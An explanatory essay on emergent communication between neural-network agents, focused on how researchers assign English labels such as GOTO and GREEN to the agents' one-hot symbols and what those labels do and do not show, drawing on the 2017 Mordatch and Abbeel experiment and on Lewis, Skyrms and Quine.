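# English labels for the symbols that AI agents invent: how they are assigned and what they show

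## What the agents send each other, and what a one-hot vector is

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop in training because it earns reward. Typically, two neural networks share a task that neither can do alone. One can send the other items, called symbols, from a small fixed vocabulary, and a training procedure adjusts both networks until they score well. As Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the symbols start with no meanings or rules of use and acquire both as the networks perform the task together.

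Accounts of such experiments nonetheless tend to contain a lot of English. Researchers write labels such as GOTO or GREEN beside the symbols, as Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) did in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, so the record of a game reads like a terse conversation. The agents receive each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol, and never receive the English label. How much a reader can learn from a label depends on what the network does with that vector and how it learned to do so in training.

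### The referential game

Much of the research uses the referential game, in which a sender must get a receiver to pick one object, the target, from several candidates. The other candidates are called distractors. The game descends from the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Lewis's starting example was Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea.

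Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, gave neural networks a version with photographs of 463 everyday kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars. One round goes like this:

1. The program draws two photographs of different kinds of thing and marks one as the target.
2. The sender gets both photographs, always with the target first, so it has the information about which is which.
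3. The sender emits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The receiver gets that symbol and the same two photographs in random order, with no mark on the target, and picks one.
5. If the receiver picks the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

The sender has no access to the random order in which the receiver gets the pictures in step 4, so a symbol for "the left-hand picture" would be useless. The symbol has to depend on something in the photographs themselves, which both networks receive as lists of numbers computed by an image-recognition network.

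The rules don't require a symbol to stand for a human category. With only two candidate pictures, a symbol only has to distinguish the target from one distractor. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, one sender design won 99% of its test games using just two of its 100 available symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a pair of agents might need only two symbols if they compare the brightness of certain patches in the two pictures.

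Researchers vary the game in ways that affect what a symbol could come to mean. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, lists some of the choices: whether the sender sees the distractors, how many distractors the receiver faces, and whether the receiver gets the same picture of the target as the sender or a similar one. With a similar picture, the agents can't use some tricks that depend on matching fine detail.

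Researchers still use the basic one-round game. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) treats it as a standard benchmark. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two language models with fixed weights play it using scrambled, opaque symbols, for the same shared reward of 1 or 0.

### Three symbols as three lists

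Take a vocabulary of three symbols. Their one-hot vectors are:

- symbol 1: (1, 0, 0)
- symbol 2: (0, 1, 0)
- symbol 3: (0, 0, 1)

A vocabulary of 100 symbols works the same way, with lists 100 entries long. Two vectors can be compared by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For symbols 1 and 2, the dot product is 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 0, so the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. The distance between them is √((1−0)² + (0−1)² + (0−0)²) = √2, or about 1.41. Every other pair of symbols gives the same two results, whatever the size of the vocabulary, because any two different one-hot vectors differ in exactly two places, by 1 each time.

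One-hot vectors therefore don't encode any similarity between symbols. The textbook chapter *Word Embedding (word2vec)* gives this as the main reason they usually represent English words poorly. For example, "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "Tuesday". The same property is an advantage for studying emergent communication. If the researchers had sent the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead, symbol 1 would have started out closer to symbol 2 than to symbol 3, which would have given the networks an unintended ordering.

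Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, regard the equal spacing of one-hot vectors as a defect. They show that it is optimal for a noisy channel only under restrictive conditions, including that all symbols are equally frequent and all confusions between them are equally harmful. They instead let the agents learn each symbol's position, so that symbols with related uses can be close together. They tested both one-hot and learned symbols in a game where a speaker directs a listener to one of nine landmarks, arranged in groups of three, and the listener loses points for ending up far from the right one.

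On a clean channel the two codes did about equally well, with median scores of −65 for the learned code and −66 for one-hot vectors. When the researchers added noise, the scores fell to −100 for the learned code and −132 for one-hot vectors. The learned code did better because its garbled symbols tended to turn into symbols for neighbouring landmarks. The equal spacing of one-hot vectors was therefore a clear disadvantage only when noise damaged the messages. Most experiments with labelled symbols use a clean channel and plain one-hot vectors, and *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) calls a set-up of this type about as "vanilla" as any in the literature.

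### What the receiver makes of the list

The receiver first multiplies the one-hot vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, its weights, with one column for each symbol. Because the vector has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, the multiplication picks out the matching column, which is the symbol's embedding. In the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the embedding has 50 entries. The receiver also turns each photograph into a list of 50 numbers, takes the dot product of each list with the embedding, and tends to pick the photograph with the higher dot product.

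Suppose that a trained receiver represents each photograph as a vector with two entries instead of 50, and that a photograph of a dog becomes (1, 0) and one of a car becomes (−1, 1).

| Symbol | One-hot vector | Embedding | Score for dog | Score for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 2) | −2 | 4 |

The one-hot vectors are all √2 apart. The embeddings of symbols 1 and 2 are 1 apart, and the embedding of symbol 3 is at least 5 from both. If the receiver turns scores into probabilities with the usual softmax at temperature 1, it picks the dog about 99% of the time on symbol 1, 98% on symbol 2 and well under 1% on symbol 3. The first two symbols are near-synonyms for this receiver, at least when it chooses between a dog and a car.

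Before training, the columns hold arbitrary numbers, so any similarity between them is accidental. After training, similarity between columns can reflect how the receiver uses the symbols. The trained network can therefore treat two symbols as related even though their one-hot vectors carry no meaning and bear no relation to each other.

The embedding belongs to the receiver, which shares no weights with the sender in this experiment, so two symbols with similar embeddings may still mean different things to the sender. For example, the sender could use symbol 1 for dogs and symbol 2 for cats. If the receiver was only trained to tell animals from vehicles, it might learn similar embeddings for both symbols, and a researcher who inspected only those embeddings would take the symbols for synonyms.

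The numbering of the symbols is arbitrary, and a symbol's meaning does not depend on its number. If we swap symbols 3 and 7 in any trained pair of agents, by exchanging the two outputs in the sender and the two corresponding columns in the receiver, every game has the same result as before.

### How training gives a symbol a use

If the vectors start out interchangeable, training has to give them different uses, and the simplest way is trial and error. Early in the photograph game, the sender has a dog as its target and happens to send symbol 2. The receiver guesses, and with two pictures it is right half the time. When it is right, both agents are rewarded, and a rule called REINFORCE adjusts their weights so that each becomes more likely to repeat its choice in similar circumstances. The sender is now slightly more likely to use symbol 2 for dogs, and the receiver is slightly more likely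 to pick a dog when it receives symbol 2. This small advantage compounds over many rounds. If the first lucky guesses had been different, symbol 3 might have been used for dogs instead. Lazaridou and colleagues ran 50,000 updates of 32 games each, with success as the only training signal.

Learning this way is slow because a single number per round is used to judge every choice that led to it. For example, a good symbol followed by a bad guess gets no reward. Mordatch and Abbeel avoided such methods partly because the estimates they produce vary so much from sample to sample, a problem that gets worse when agents send symbols one after another.

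The other common method replaces the choice of symbol with a smooth stand-in. Networks normally learn by gradients: one calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the result, then changes the weights accordingly. Picking a single symbol interrupts the calculation, since a small change in the sender's weights usually leaves the symbol as it was and occasionally switches it to another. There is no slope to follow. The Gumbel-Softmax method instead takes the sender's probabilities p for the symbols, adds random noise g to their logarithms, and computes for each symbol k

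yₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The results are positive and add up to 1. The lower the temperature τ, the closer they come to a true one-hot vector. Ignoring the noise, probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become roughly (0.07, 0.91, 0.02) at 0.5. Because every step is smooth, the gradient can pass from the receiver's result back through the message to the sender's weights, so training can adjust those weights using specific information about how a different message would have changed the outcome. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) compared a version of this method with reinforcement learning and found that the former converged much faster.

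During such training, the receiver may get blends of several symbols. Mordatch and Abbeel trained their agents on these blends and switched to single, discrete symbols for testing. Tucker and colleagues' agents sent one-hot vectors even in training, and the smooth version was used only to calculate gradients. In both cases the agents end up exchanging discrete symbols, which are what researchers label.

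### Grounded, compositional, holistic

The resulting protocol is the whole learned pattern of which messages agents send and how receivers respond. A symbol is grounded when its use is tied to something the agent encounters in its environment. *Learning to communicate* (2017), an OpenAI post about the work of Mordatch and Abbeel, gives the example of a speaker who associates the word "tree" with images or experiences of trees. Similarly, a symbol that an agent sends when it observes a green landmark is grounded in green landmarks.

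"Grounding" also has a second meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues write of "grounding" the agents' code in natural language, by which they mean teaching the sender to use particular symbols for things with particular English names. A symbol can be grounded in the first sense but not the second if it has a regular, useful connection to the world but no English word fits it. Peters and colleagues allow that agents might ground their symbols in concepts of their own that differ from those of human languages. They note that this would be hard to measure, because the available measures compare an emergent language with concepts people already have.

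A protocol is compositional when the parts of a message each contribute a stable part of its meaning, as "red" and "towel" do in "red towel". It is holistic when only whole messages have meanings. OpenAI reports that agents with a large vocabulary drifted towards the holistic kind, eventually using a single utterance for something like "red agent, go to blue landmark". Messages of several symbols can be holistic as well, as in the right-hand column of this invented example:

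| Object | Compositional protocol | Holistic protocol |
|---|---|---|
| green circle | 7 2 | 4 9 |
| green square | 7 5 | 7 2 |
| red circle | 3 2 | 2 7 |
| red square | 3 5 | 9 4 |

Both protocols identify all four objects without error, so an agent playing for reward has no reason to prefer either. But for ten colours and ten shapes, a compositional protocol needs only 20 symbols, while one with a separate symbol for each combination needs 100. In the middle column, GREEN is a reasonable label for symbol 7. In the right-hand column, symbol 7 occurs in the messages for a green square and a red circle, which share neither colour nor shape, so any English label for that symbol alone would be wrong. Anyone who labels single symbols in longer messages is therefore assuming that the protocol is at least roughly compositional.

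Suppose a researcher looks through a few thousand games and writes GREEN beside symbol 7. Readers can't tell from the label alone what the researcher is claiming. It could be only a convenient name, easier to remember than a number. It could also record that the sender tends to emit 7 when the target is green. That wouldn't show that the receiver goes to green things when it gets a 7, since a receiver can ignore what it is sent. Most readers will assume a stronger claim than either, that 7 has to do with colour rather than with brightness or one landmark that happened to be green, and that the agents would use it in the same way for green things they had never encountered.

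## Labelling by hand: the OpenAI experiment of 2017

The labels GOTO and GREEN come from an experiment that Mordatch and Abbeel, of OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, published in March 2017. Unlike the agents in a referential game, these agents moved around a simulated world and had no fixed roles as sender or receiver, and several could send symbols at once. The researchers wrote English words beside the symbols by hand. They also described what the agents did in some unusual situations, so readers can check the words against the behaviour.

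### The world and its rewards

The world is a flat plane with coloured landmarks and coloured agents. At each time step an agent can move, look at a point, and either send one symbol to all the other agents or stay silent. The vocabulary has at most 20 symbols, and each agent has a small memory that lets it combine symbols arriving one after another.

Every agent has a private goal, which consists of an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should perform the action. For example, the blue agent's goal might be for the red agent to look at the green landmark's location. The red agent has no access to this goal, so the blue agent has to communicate it. The blue agent receives the location only as a position, with no reference to a landmark or colour, so it has to learn in training to connect the position with the colour of the landmark there.

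For a "go to" goal, the reward at each step is

r = −(‖p − g‖² + ‖u‖² + ‖c‖²).

Here p is the position of the agent that should move and g is its destination, so the first term is the squared distance left to travel. The other two terms penalize the agent that has the goal for its physical actions (u) and for any symbol it sends (c). All agents share the total reward, so a sender's reward rises when the receiver gets closer to its destination.

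Each agent ran its own copy of a single network. At every update, the researchers simulated 1,024 random worlds and passed the gradient of the total reward back through the messages and the physics.

In testing, the agents' physical reward was −0.392 with communication and −0.920 without it. The maximum is 0, which an agent that has to travel cannot reach, so communication closed more than half of the gap between the reward and 0. The training rewards were similar, at −0.332 and −0.919, so the switch from blended to single symbols lowered the reward only slightly.

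The symbols must be responsible for most of this gain, because the agents in these runs couldn't observe each other. When the researchers turned the symbols off and let agents observe each other's gaze, the agents learned to point at landmarks by looking at them. When gaze was hidden too, the sender moved to the destination to guide the receiver there. If the receiver could observe neither the sender's gaze nor its movements, the sender pushed it to the target.

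A higher reward doesn't show what any symbol means. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept such a gain as a sign that agents make some use of the channel, but call it a coarse measure. The score of −0.392 here would be the same if someone shuffled the English labels.

### The two printed exchanges

The simpler exchange comes from worlds with two agents and several landmarks and actions. The green agent sends the symbol labelled GOTO, then the one labelled GREEN, while the blue agent sends GOTO, then BLUE. The colour words refer to landmarks, not to the agents that send them. Neither message includes a symbol for the agent that should act, since there is only one other agent.

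When a receiver gets GOTO, it starts moving towards the average position (centroid) of the landmarks. When the colour symbol arrives, it turns towards the landmark of that colour. Mordatch and Abbeel explain that GOTO comes first because travel takes time, and this order lets the receiver set off before it receives the destination.

With three agents, the sender also has to indicate who should act, and three new symbols appear for this purpose. In the printed example, the red agent sends GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT, which means that the blue agent should go to the red landmark. The blue agent sends RED-AGENT, GREEN, LOOKAT, which means that the red agent should look at the green landmark. The green agent stays silent.

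The action comes first in one of these messages and last in the other. The researchers report that the language has no set word order and that each symbol contributes to the meaning independently. They compare this to case marking, in which the form of a word shows its role in the sentence. An English reader will probably still read "GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT" as a command with an object and an addressee. The position of LOOKAT may also have a physical explanation. In the simulation, an agent can redirect its gaze in a single step, so the receiver gains less from an early LOOKAT than from an early GOTO.

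### What the researchers claimed for the labels

Mordatch and Abbeel write that they chose the labels "purely for interpretability and visualization" and that the labels "carry no meaning for training". In its post about the work, OpenAI describes them as "English words that capture their meaning". The two statements are compatible, though OpenAI's seems much bolder. Training would have gone exactly the same way if the researchers had written BANANA instead of GREEN, but GREEN may still be a good translation of the symbol, as OpenAI claims.

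Besides their remark about training, the researchers make a claim about what the symbols mean, and that claim needs evidence. They write elsewhere in the paper that the symbols "become assigned to interpretable concepts", and they report a symbol for each landmark colour and each type of action. The remark about training should therefore not be read as denying that the symbols have English meanings.

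The researchers don't explain in either text how they chose the words. They don't report how many games they inspected, whether a second person labelled the symbols independently, or what would have made them reject a label. Their evidence of consistent use is a figure showing the streams of symbols in 10,000 test trials, before and after training, and videos of sample games. They write that the agents "largely settle" on a consistent set of symbols for each meaning.

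The paper gives no number for "largely". To judge the label GREEN, we would need to know how often agents send that symbol when their goal is at a green landmark, and how often they send it when the goal is somewhere else. If the symbol matched the goal 99% of the time, the label would be a very good guide to the sender's goal. At 80%, it would mislead readers fairly often. The figure and the videos are consistent with a high rate, but they don't show what the rate is.

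Because the agents share one network, their consistent use of symbols also shows less than it would if their networks were separate. When the green agent and the blue agent both send the same symbol for "go to", they are running the same weights, so they send alike by construction. In the photograph game of the previous section, the sender and receiver were separate networks that had to converge on a code. The shared network still has to learn to respond appropriately to the symbols it sends, because different parts of it handle incoming and outgoing symbols.

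Lowe and colleagues point out that printing sample messages beside the sender's inputs usually tests only whether the messages depend on what the sender observes. Mordatch and Abbeel also describe how receivers respond, and these descriptions are their best evidence about what the symbols mean.

### The codes that the researchers trained away

The first versions of the experiment produced codes that would have been much harder to label. OpenAI writes that the agents "frequently invented languages that didn't display the compositional traits we wanted", and lists the changes the researchers made in response.

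In one early code, which resembled Morse, the agents used a single symbol and put the information into the pauses between its repetitions. As an invented example, "4, silence, 4" might send the receiver to the green landmark and "4, 4, silence" to the red one. No English word would fit symbol 4 in such a code, because all the information is in the timing. The researchers responded by adding a small penalty for every symbol sent and a preference for finishing the task quickly. Speed matters because a timing code takes longer. With three symbols, a sender can distinguish three landmarks in one time step, but with one symbol and silence it needs two.

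Other agents used one symbol for a whole sentence, the holistic tendency described in the previous section. OpenAI objected that the vocabulary for such a code grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, and that the code didn't suit its goal of building AI that people can interpret. In the largest environment, with three agents, three actions and three landmarks, a holistic code would need up to 27 symbols, compared with nine for a compositional code.

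The obvious remedy is a smaller vocabulary. Mordatch and Abbeel tried this and found that training got stuck on poor solutions in which different concepts shared a symbol. They kept the limit of 20 and added a reward for using symbols that were already popular. It treats the symbols as if they came from a Dirichlet process, a statistical model in which common items become more common. The probability of symbol cₖ is

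p(cₖ) = nₖ / (α + n − 1),

where nₖ is the number of times agents have sent that symbol, n is the total number of symbols sent, and α is a constant that sets how much room the model leaves for new symbols. Each time an agent sends cₖ, the reward changes by log p(cₖ).

Suppose the agents have sent 1,000 symbols and α is 1. A symbol they have sent 500 times has a probability of 0.5, so sending it gives a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.7. For a symbol they have sent 10 times, the reward is log 0.01, or about −4.6. If the agents use both for green landmarks, they gain 3.9 points each time they replace the rare symbol with the common one, which also makes the common one more common. The reward therefore discourages synonyms, and a researcher is more likely to find one symbol for each English word. The agents used many symbols early in training, while they were exploring, and later used only about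 as many as a compositional code needs.

Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) later questioned this kind of pressure. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, they consider a limit on vocabulary size hard to reconcile with the capacity of human memory. They prefer a penalty based on the principle of least effort, which favours confident choices of symbol and, indirectly, short messages. In a referential game with pictures of coloured shapes, this penalty cut the average number of symbols in use from 20.67 to 13, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. How many symbols a researcher has to label can therefore depend heavily on the training penalty, even when the agents perform about equally well.

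Another of Mordatch and Abbeel's rewards acted on the content of the messages. Each agent's network also had to predict the other agents' goals from their messages, and at the end of each game all the agents lost reward in proportion to the squared error:

r_g = −Σ ‖ĝ − g‖²,

where ĝ is one agent's prediction of another agent's goal g, and the sum runs over all pairs of agents. The agents didn't use these predictions to choose their actions. The researchers added the term to help training avoid poor solutions, and it encouraged messages from which a receiver can recover the sender's goal. The goal itself already listed the action, the location and the agent separately, with the action as a one-hot vector of its own. GOTO and LOOKAT therefore correspond to categories that the researchers had built into the agents' inputs.

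The agents' total reward had terms for using popular symbols and for conveying goals, as well as for success at moving and looking, and all of these shaped the code. The paper describes the agents as having "no explicit language usage goals, such as making correct utterances", which is true in the sense that no symbol was correct in advance.

Some agents developed symbols that OpenAI translates as "top-most" and "left-most", which worked because all agents shared one coordinate system. The researchers worried that such words were too specific to the simulation and might cause problems if the geography changed, so they gave each agent its own frame of reference, centred on itself and rotated by a random angle. One agent's "left" was now unrelated to another's, and the agents switched to colours.

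All these changes made English labels easier to apply, and the labels may well be accurate for the resulting code. But their good fit is poor evidence that agents left to themselves would divide up the world as English speakers do, because the researchers changed the set-up whenever the agents did something else. Mordatch and Abbeel openly attribute the compositional structure partly to the vocabulary penalty and partly to training on many kinds of task at once. They do not settle whether other set-ups would also need such variety.

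### Checking the words against the behaviour

In English, "go to" needs a destination, and a person who heard only those words would probably wait for the rest. An agent that receives only GOTO heads for the centroid of all the landmarks. The researchers explain that this keeps the agent equidistant from the landmarks, but a centroid usually isn't equidistant. For landmarks at 0, 3 and 9 on a line, the centroid is at 4, and its distances from them are 4, 1 and 5.

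The reward gives a better explanation. If an agent at position p is equally likely to have to go to any of the landmarks x₁, x₂ and so on, with centroid x̄, then

average of ‖p − xⱼ‖² = ‖p − x̄‖² + average of ‖xⱼ − x̄‖².

The agent cannot change the last term, so the expected distance penalty is smallest when p = x̄. An agent that is penalised for squared distance does best to wait at the centroid when it has no information about its destination.

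Agents trained without any communication also go to the centroid, so a receiver that gets GOTO might have gone there without a message. Mordatch and Abbeel don't report what a trained receiver does in the same situation when it gets silence or LOOKAT, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement GOTO causes. If the receiver stays still in those cases, "start moving" would be a good translation. The English label suggests that the receiver has already been shown to stay still.

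The evidence for the colour labels is better. When the researchers added landmarks in new colours, the agents never went towards them, so a colour symbol doesn't send the receiver to just any landmark. When two landmarks had the same colour and the sender's goal was at only one of them, the sender still sent the colour symbol, and the receiver went to the point midway between the two. This supports a connection with colour, since a symbol for one particular landmark should have sent the receiver to that landmark. But a person asked to go to "the green landmark" would pick one of the two or ask which, rather than stop between them.

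If two senders directed an agent to different landmarks, it also averaged the two goals and headed for the point halfway between them. This is the best compromise under the experiment's shared reward, because it minimises the sum of the two squared distances. But an English speaker told to go to both the bank and the station would hardly consider going to a point halfway between them to be obedience.

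In all these cases, the receiver acts as if it used each symbol to narrow down a set of possible destinations, then moved to the average of those left. GREEN would mean something like "keep only the green ones". This translation is clumsier than the label but, unlike the label, it predicts what happens with two green landmarks. It still only describes the behaviour. The agents never encountered conflicting orders or duplicate colours in training, and the averaging might come from the network's design, which pools the results of processing each message and each object.

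The labels RED and RED-AGENT share an English word, but they stand for two separate symbols, whose one-hot vectors are no more alike than those of any other pair. The shared word wrongly suggests that the agents have a general symbol for red and add something to it when they refer to an agent. RED-LANDMARK would be a more careful label for the symbol that the researchers call RED. RED-AGENT isn't quite a name, because when the researchers put several agents of the same colour into a world, all of them carried out an order addressed to that colour.

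A symbol's meaning also depends on what the agents can leave unsaid. They formed no symbols for landmarks when there was only one, and none for actions when only one action was possible. If the only possible action is to go somewhere, a single colour symbol is enough to convey "go to the green landmark". The agents' behaviour in that world would fit either GREEN or GO-TO-GREEN as a label. The researchers describe the results as a number of specialised languages, so a label that suits a symbol in one environment may not suit a symbol with a similar use in another.

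### The labels in the press

Some press coverage explained where the English words came from. Inverse's *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language* noted that in the video "the English word 'red' is substituted for the nonsense symbol" that the agents used. It also reported that an agent sent to "green" in a world with two green landmarks stops midway between them, so readers could see that the English word was only an approximation.

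Inverse was less reliable on the details of the code. It wrote that agents always prefer "Go Red" to "Red Go", but the researchers call that order only typical and report no fixed order in the three-agent language. It also described the remedy for the Morse-like code as a penalty for reusing a word, but the penalty applied to every symbol sent, and a separate reward encouraged agents to reuse popular symbols.

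Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI develops bots that can create their own language* likewise reported that the researchers had assigned English words to the bots' "numerical strings", but added that the researchers gave the bots clues such as "Go to" and "Look at". The agents' private goals did include the type of action, but as a one-hot vector rather than an English phrase, and the agents had to develop symbols for the actions themselves.

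Other reports didn't mention the substitution. In *Robots learn to work together by chatting in new language they created*, Sulleyman (2017) wrote in *The Independent* that the robots composed "sentences comprising multiple words". Sulleyman also mentioned that the researchers hoped to build a translator bot, which at least implies that the language wasn't English. BGR's *Elon Musk’s lab forced bots to create their own language* (2017) described bots that "assigned text characters" to themselves, to actions and to obstacles. A reader who then watched the video could easily have mistaken the words on the screen for those characters.

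Three months later, Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) mentioned the experiment alongside Facebook's negotiating bots, which had produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Facebook's bots had generated the English themselves, and it looked like nonsense, whereas the English in OpenAI's experiment made sense because people had chosen it to fit the agents' symbols.

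OpenAI expected hand labelling to become difficult as the agents' languages grew more complex, and planned to automate translation by having the agents communicate with others that spoke English. Researchers were still doing much of the work by hand almost nine years later. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that interpreting languages designed to be closer to human ones still "requires a lot of manual analysis". It introduces a method for reducing that work, tested on a simple two-agent signalling game.

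## Why several English words can fit the same symbol

Swapping two symbols in both agents leaves every game unchanged, and so does reshuffling the whole vocabulary. Let W be the sender's last layer of weights, with one row for each symbol, and E the receiver's first layer, with one column for each symbol. A permutation matrix P reorders the symbols. We replace W with PW and E with EPᵀ. Where the sender used to emit the one-hot vector m, it now emits Pm, and the receiver computes

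EPᵀPm = Em,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The receiver therefore gets the same embedding as before, makes the same choice and earns the same reward.

A vocabulary of 20 symbols can be rearranged in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and each gives a code that works just as well. If the agents use only nine of the symbols, many of these codes differ only in how the unused symbols are numbered, but 20!/11!, or about 61 billion, are still visibly different. Silence can't be swapped with a symbol in this way, at least in OpenAI's experiment, because agents were penalized for using symbols but not for staying silent.

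In *Signals*, a book on how signals acquire meaning, Skyrms (2008) says this symmetry makes meaning in such games purely conventional. English words are conventional in much the same way. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), starts from the platitude that people might use words to mean almost anything. So the relabelling argument shows that the number 7 is no evidence for any label, not that the symbol lacks meaning. A researcher who wants to defend GREEN has to appeal to how the agents use the symbol.

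Lewis was answering an objection that applies to agents too. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White had argued that language can't be based on conventions, because conventions are agreements and people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis replied that a convention needs only a common interest and matching expectations. Drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do, whether or not anyone agreed on it.

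Skyrms shows that even the expectations are unnecessary, using a model with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, one of them right for each state. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls for the two signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls for the two acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state to choose a signal, and the receiver draws one from the urn for that signal to choose an act. If the act is right, each adds another ball of the kind drawn to the same urn. With probability 1, they develop a perfect code. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates the two possible perfect codes for a game of this size, and which one develops depends on early luck.

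### Rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts

The way a symbol is used might still not single out one English word for it. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating the language of an isolated people without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. Quine defines the sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations that would prompt assent together with those that would prompt dissent.

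The linguist has to ask because watching isn't enough. Suppose the language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A speaker who volunteers one word at a time says only one of them when a white rabbit runs past. The linguist therefore never records two of the words for the same occasion, and can't tell that the speaker would have accepted all three. A sender that emits one symbol per round leaves the same kind of record. If symbol 4 meant "animal" but the sender preferred a more specific symbol for rabbits, a researcher who only tallied the sender's choices might conclude that 4 excludes rabbits. The researcher could come closer to Quine's questioning by giving the receiver symbol 4 with pictures of a rabbit and a car, and recording which it picks.

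In other ways the researcher's job is much easier. Quine's linguist first has to work out which of two replies means yes, whereas a researcher can feed the sender any input and read off the symbol. This settles many disputes about labels. If symbol 7 might mean either "green" or "bright", testing the sender with a dark green landmark and a bright red one should show which label fits.

Quine's argument concerns the disputes that would remain after every such test. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts. Whenever a speaker sees one of these, the others are present too, so all three translations predict assent in the same situations. "Green landmark" and "momentary stage of a green landmark" fit symbol 7 equally well for the same reason. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) calls this Quine's "argument from below": since the rival schemes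 barely affect which sentences count as true, there is no fact of the matter about what the words refer to.

In practice, the linguist will write "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recounts that Quine accepted this but insisted that the choice has no objective basis. The linguist is assuming that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. That assumption is reasonable for other people, but much weaker for a network that receives a landmark as a fresh set of numbers at each time step and whose reward doesn't depend on treating the landmark as one lasting thing. If we only want to predict where the agents will go, though, we can ignore the difference.

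### A statement or an order

Someone who labels a symbol "green" still has to choose between "it is green" and "go to the green one". Lewis's theory allows both readings. Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* defines the indicative meaning of a message as the set of states in which the sender sends it, and the imperative meaning as the set of acts it triggers.

*Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* describes a way to choose between the two, which Lewis also proposed. If the receiver has to deliberate about what to do and the sender doesn't, the signal is a statement, or "signal-that". If the sender has to deliberate and the receiver just acts, it is an order, or "signal-to". If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. Vervet monkeys may have signals of both types. When they hear the snake alarm call, they stand up and look around, so they still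 have to decide what to do. When they hear the leopard call, they usually go straight up a tree.

In OpenAI's experiment, neither side has much to deliberate about, since the program gives the sender a goal and the receiver only has to travel there. The colour symbols therefore look neutral by Lewis's test. The receiver averages two senders' destinations, which may slightly favour the statement reading, because averaging is a sensible response to two reports about where reward is available. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* similarly treats statements as signals that a receiver combines with others before it acts. But this is weak evidence, since the agents never encountered conflicting messages in training. *Evolutionary Explanations* also concludes that simple signalling games have too little structure for the distinction to be more than an interpretation.

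### Measuring what a symbol tells

Skyrms replaces the choice of an English sentence with a calculation. A signal carries information to the extent that it changes probabilities. As Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets out the measure, the content of a message m is a list with one entry for each state Sᵢ:

log₂[P(Sᵢ | m) / P(Sᵢ)].

P(Sᵢ) is the probability of the state without the message, and P(Sᵢ | m) is its probability given the message. The quantity of information is the average of these entries, weighted by the probabilities given the message:

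I(m) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | m) log₂[P(Sᵢ | m) / P(Sᵢ)].

Suppose the sender's goal is equally likely to be at a red, green or blue landmark, and the sender uses symbol 7 if and only if the goal is at the green one. The symbol raises the probability of green from 1/3 to 1, so the entry for green is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. The probabilities of red and blue fall to 0, so their entries are minus infinity, but these entries have no weight in the average. The symbol therefore carries 1.58 bits of information about the state.

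The same calculation works for acts. If the receiver goes to each landmark a third of the time overall, and goes to the green one whenever it gets symbol 7 and never otherwise, then the symbol also carries 1.58 bits about the act. "It is green" and "go to the green one" fit the symbol equally well, and measuring the same probabilities more precisely wouldn't help us choose between them.

A symbol's meaning as a statement can differ from its meaning as an order when there are too few symbols. Skyrms considers a game with three states, three acts and only two signals, in which the players can succeed at most two thirds of the time. With our landmarks, the sender might use symbol 1 for red and symbol 2 for both green and blue, while the receiver always goes to the green landmark on symbol 2. Symbol 2 carries log₂(1.5), or about 0.58 bits, about the state and the same amount about the act. But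 as a statement it means "it is green or blue", and as an order it means "go to the green one". A researcher who studied only the receiver would label symbol 2 GREEN, although the sender's goal is at the blue landmark half the times the symbol is sent.

Skyrms also describes players who miscoordinate. The sender emits a different symbol for each landmark, and the receiver responds to each symbol by reliably going to a wrong landmark. Both quantities are still 1.58 bits, although the players never succeed, so they don't show that sender and receiver use the symbol for the same thing. To find that out, a researcher has to check that the content for states matches the content for acts.

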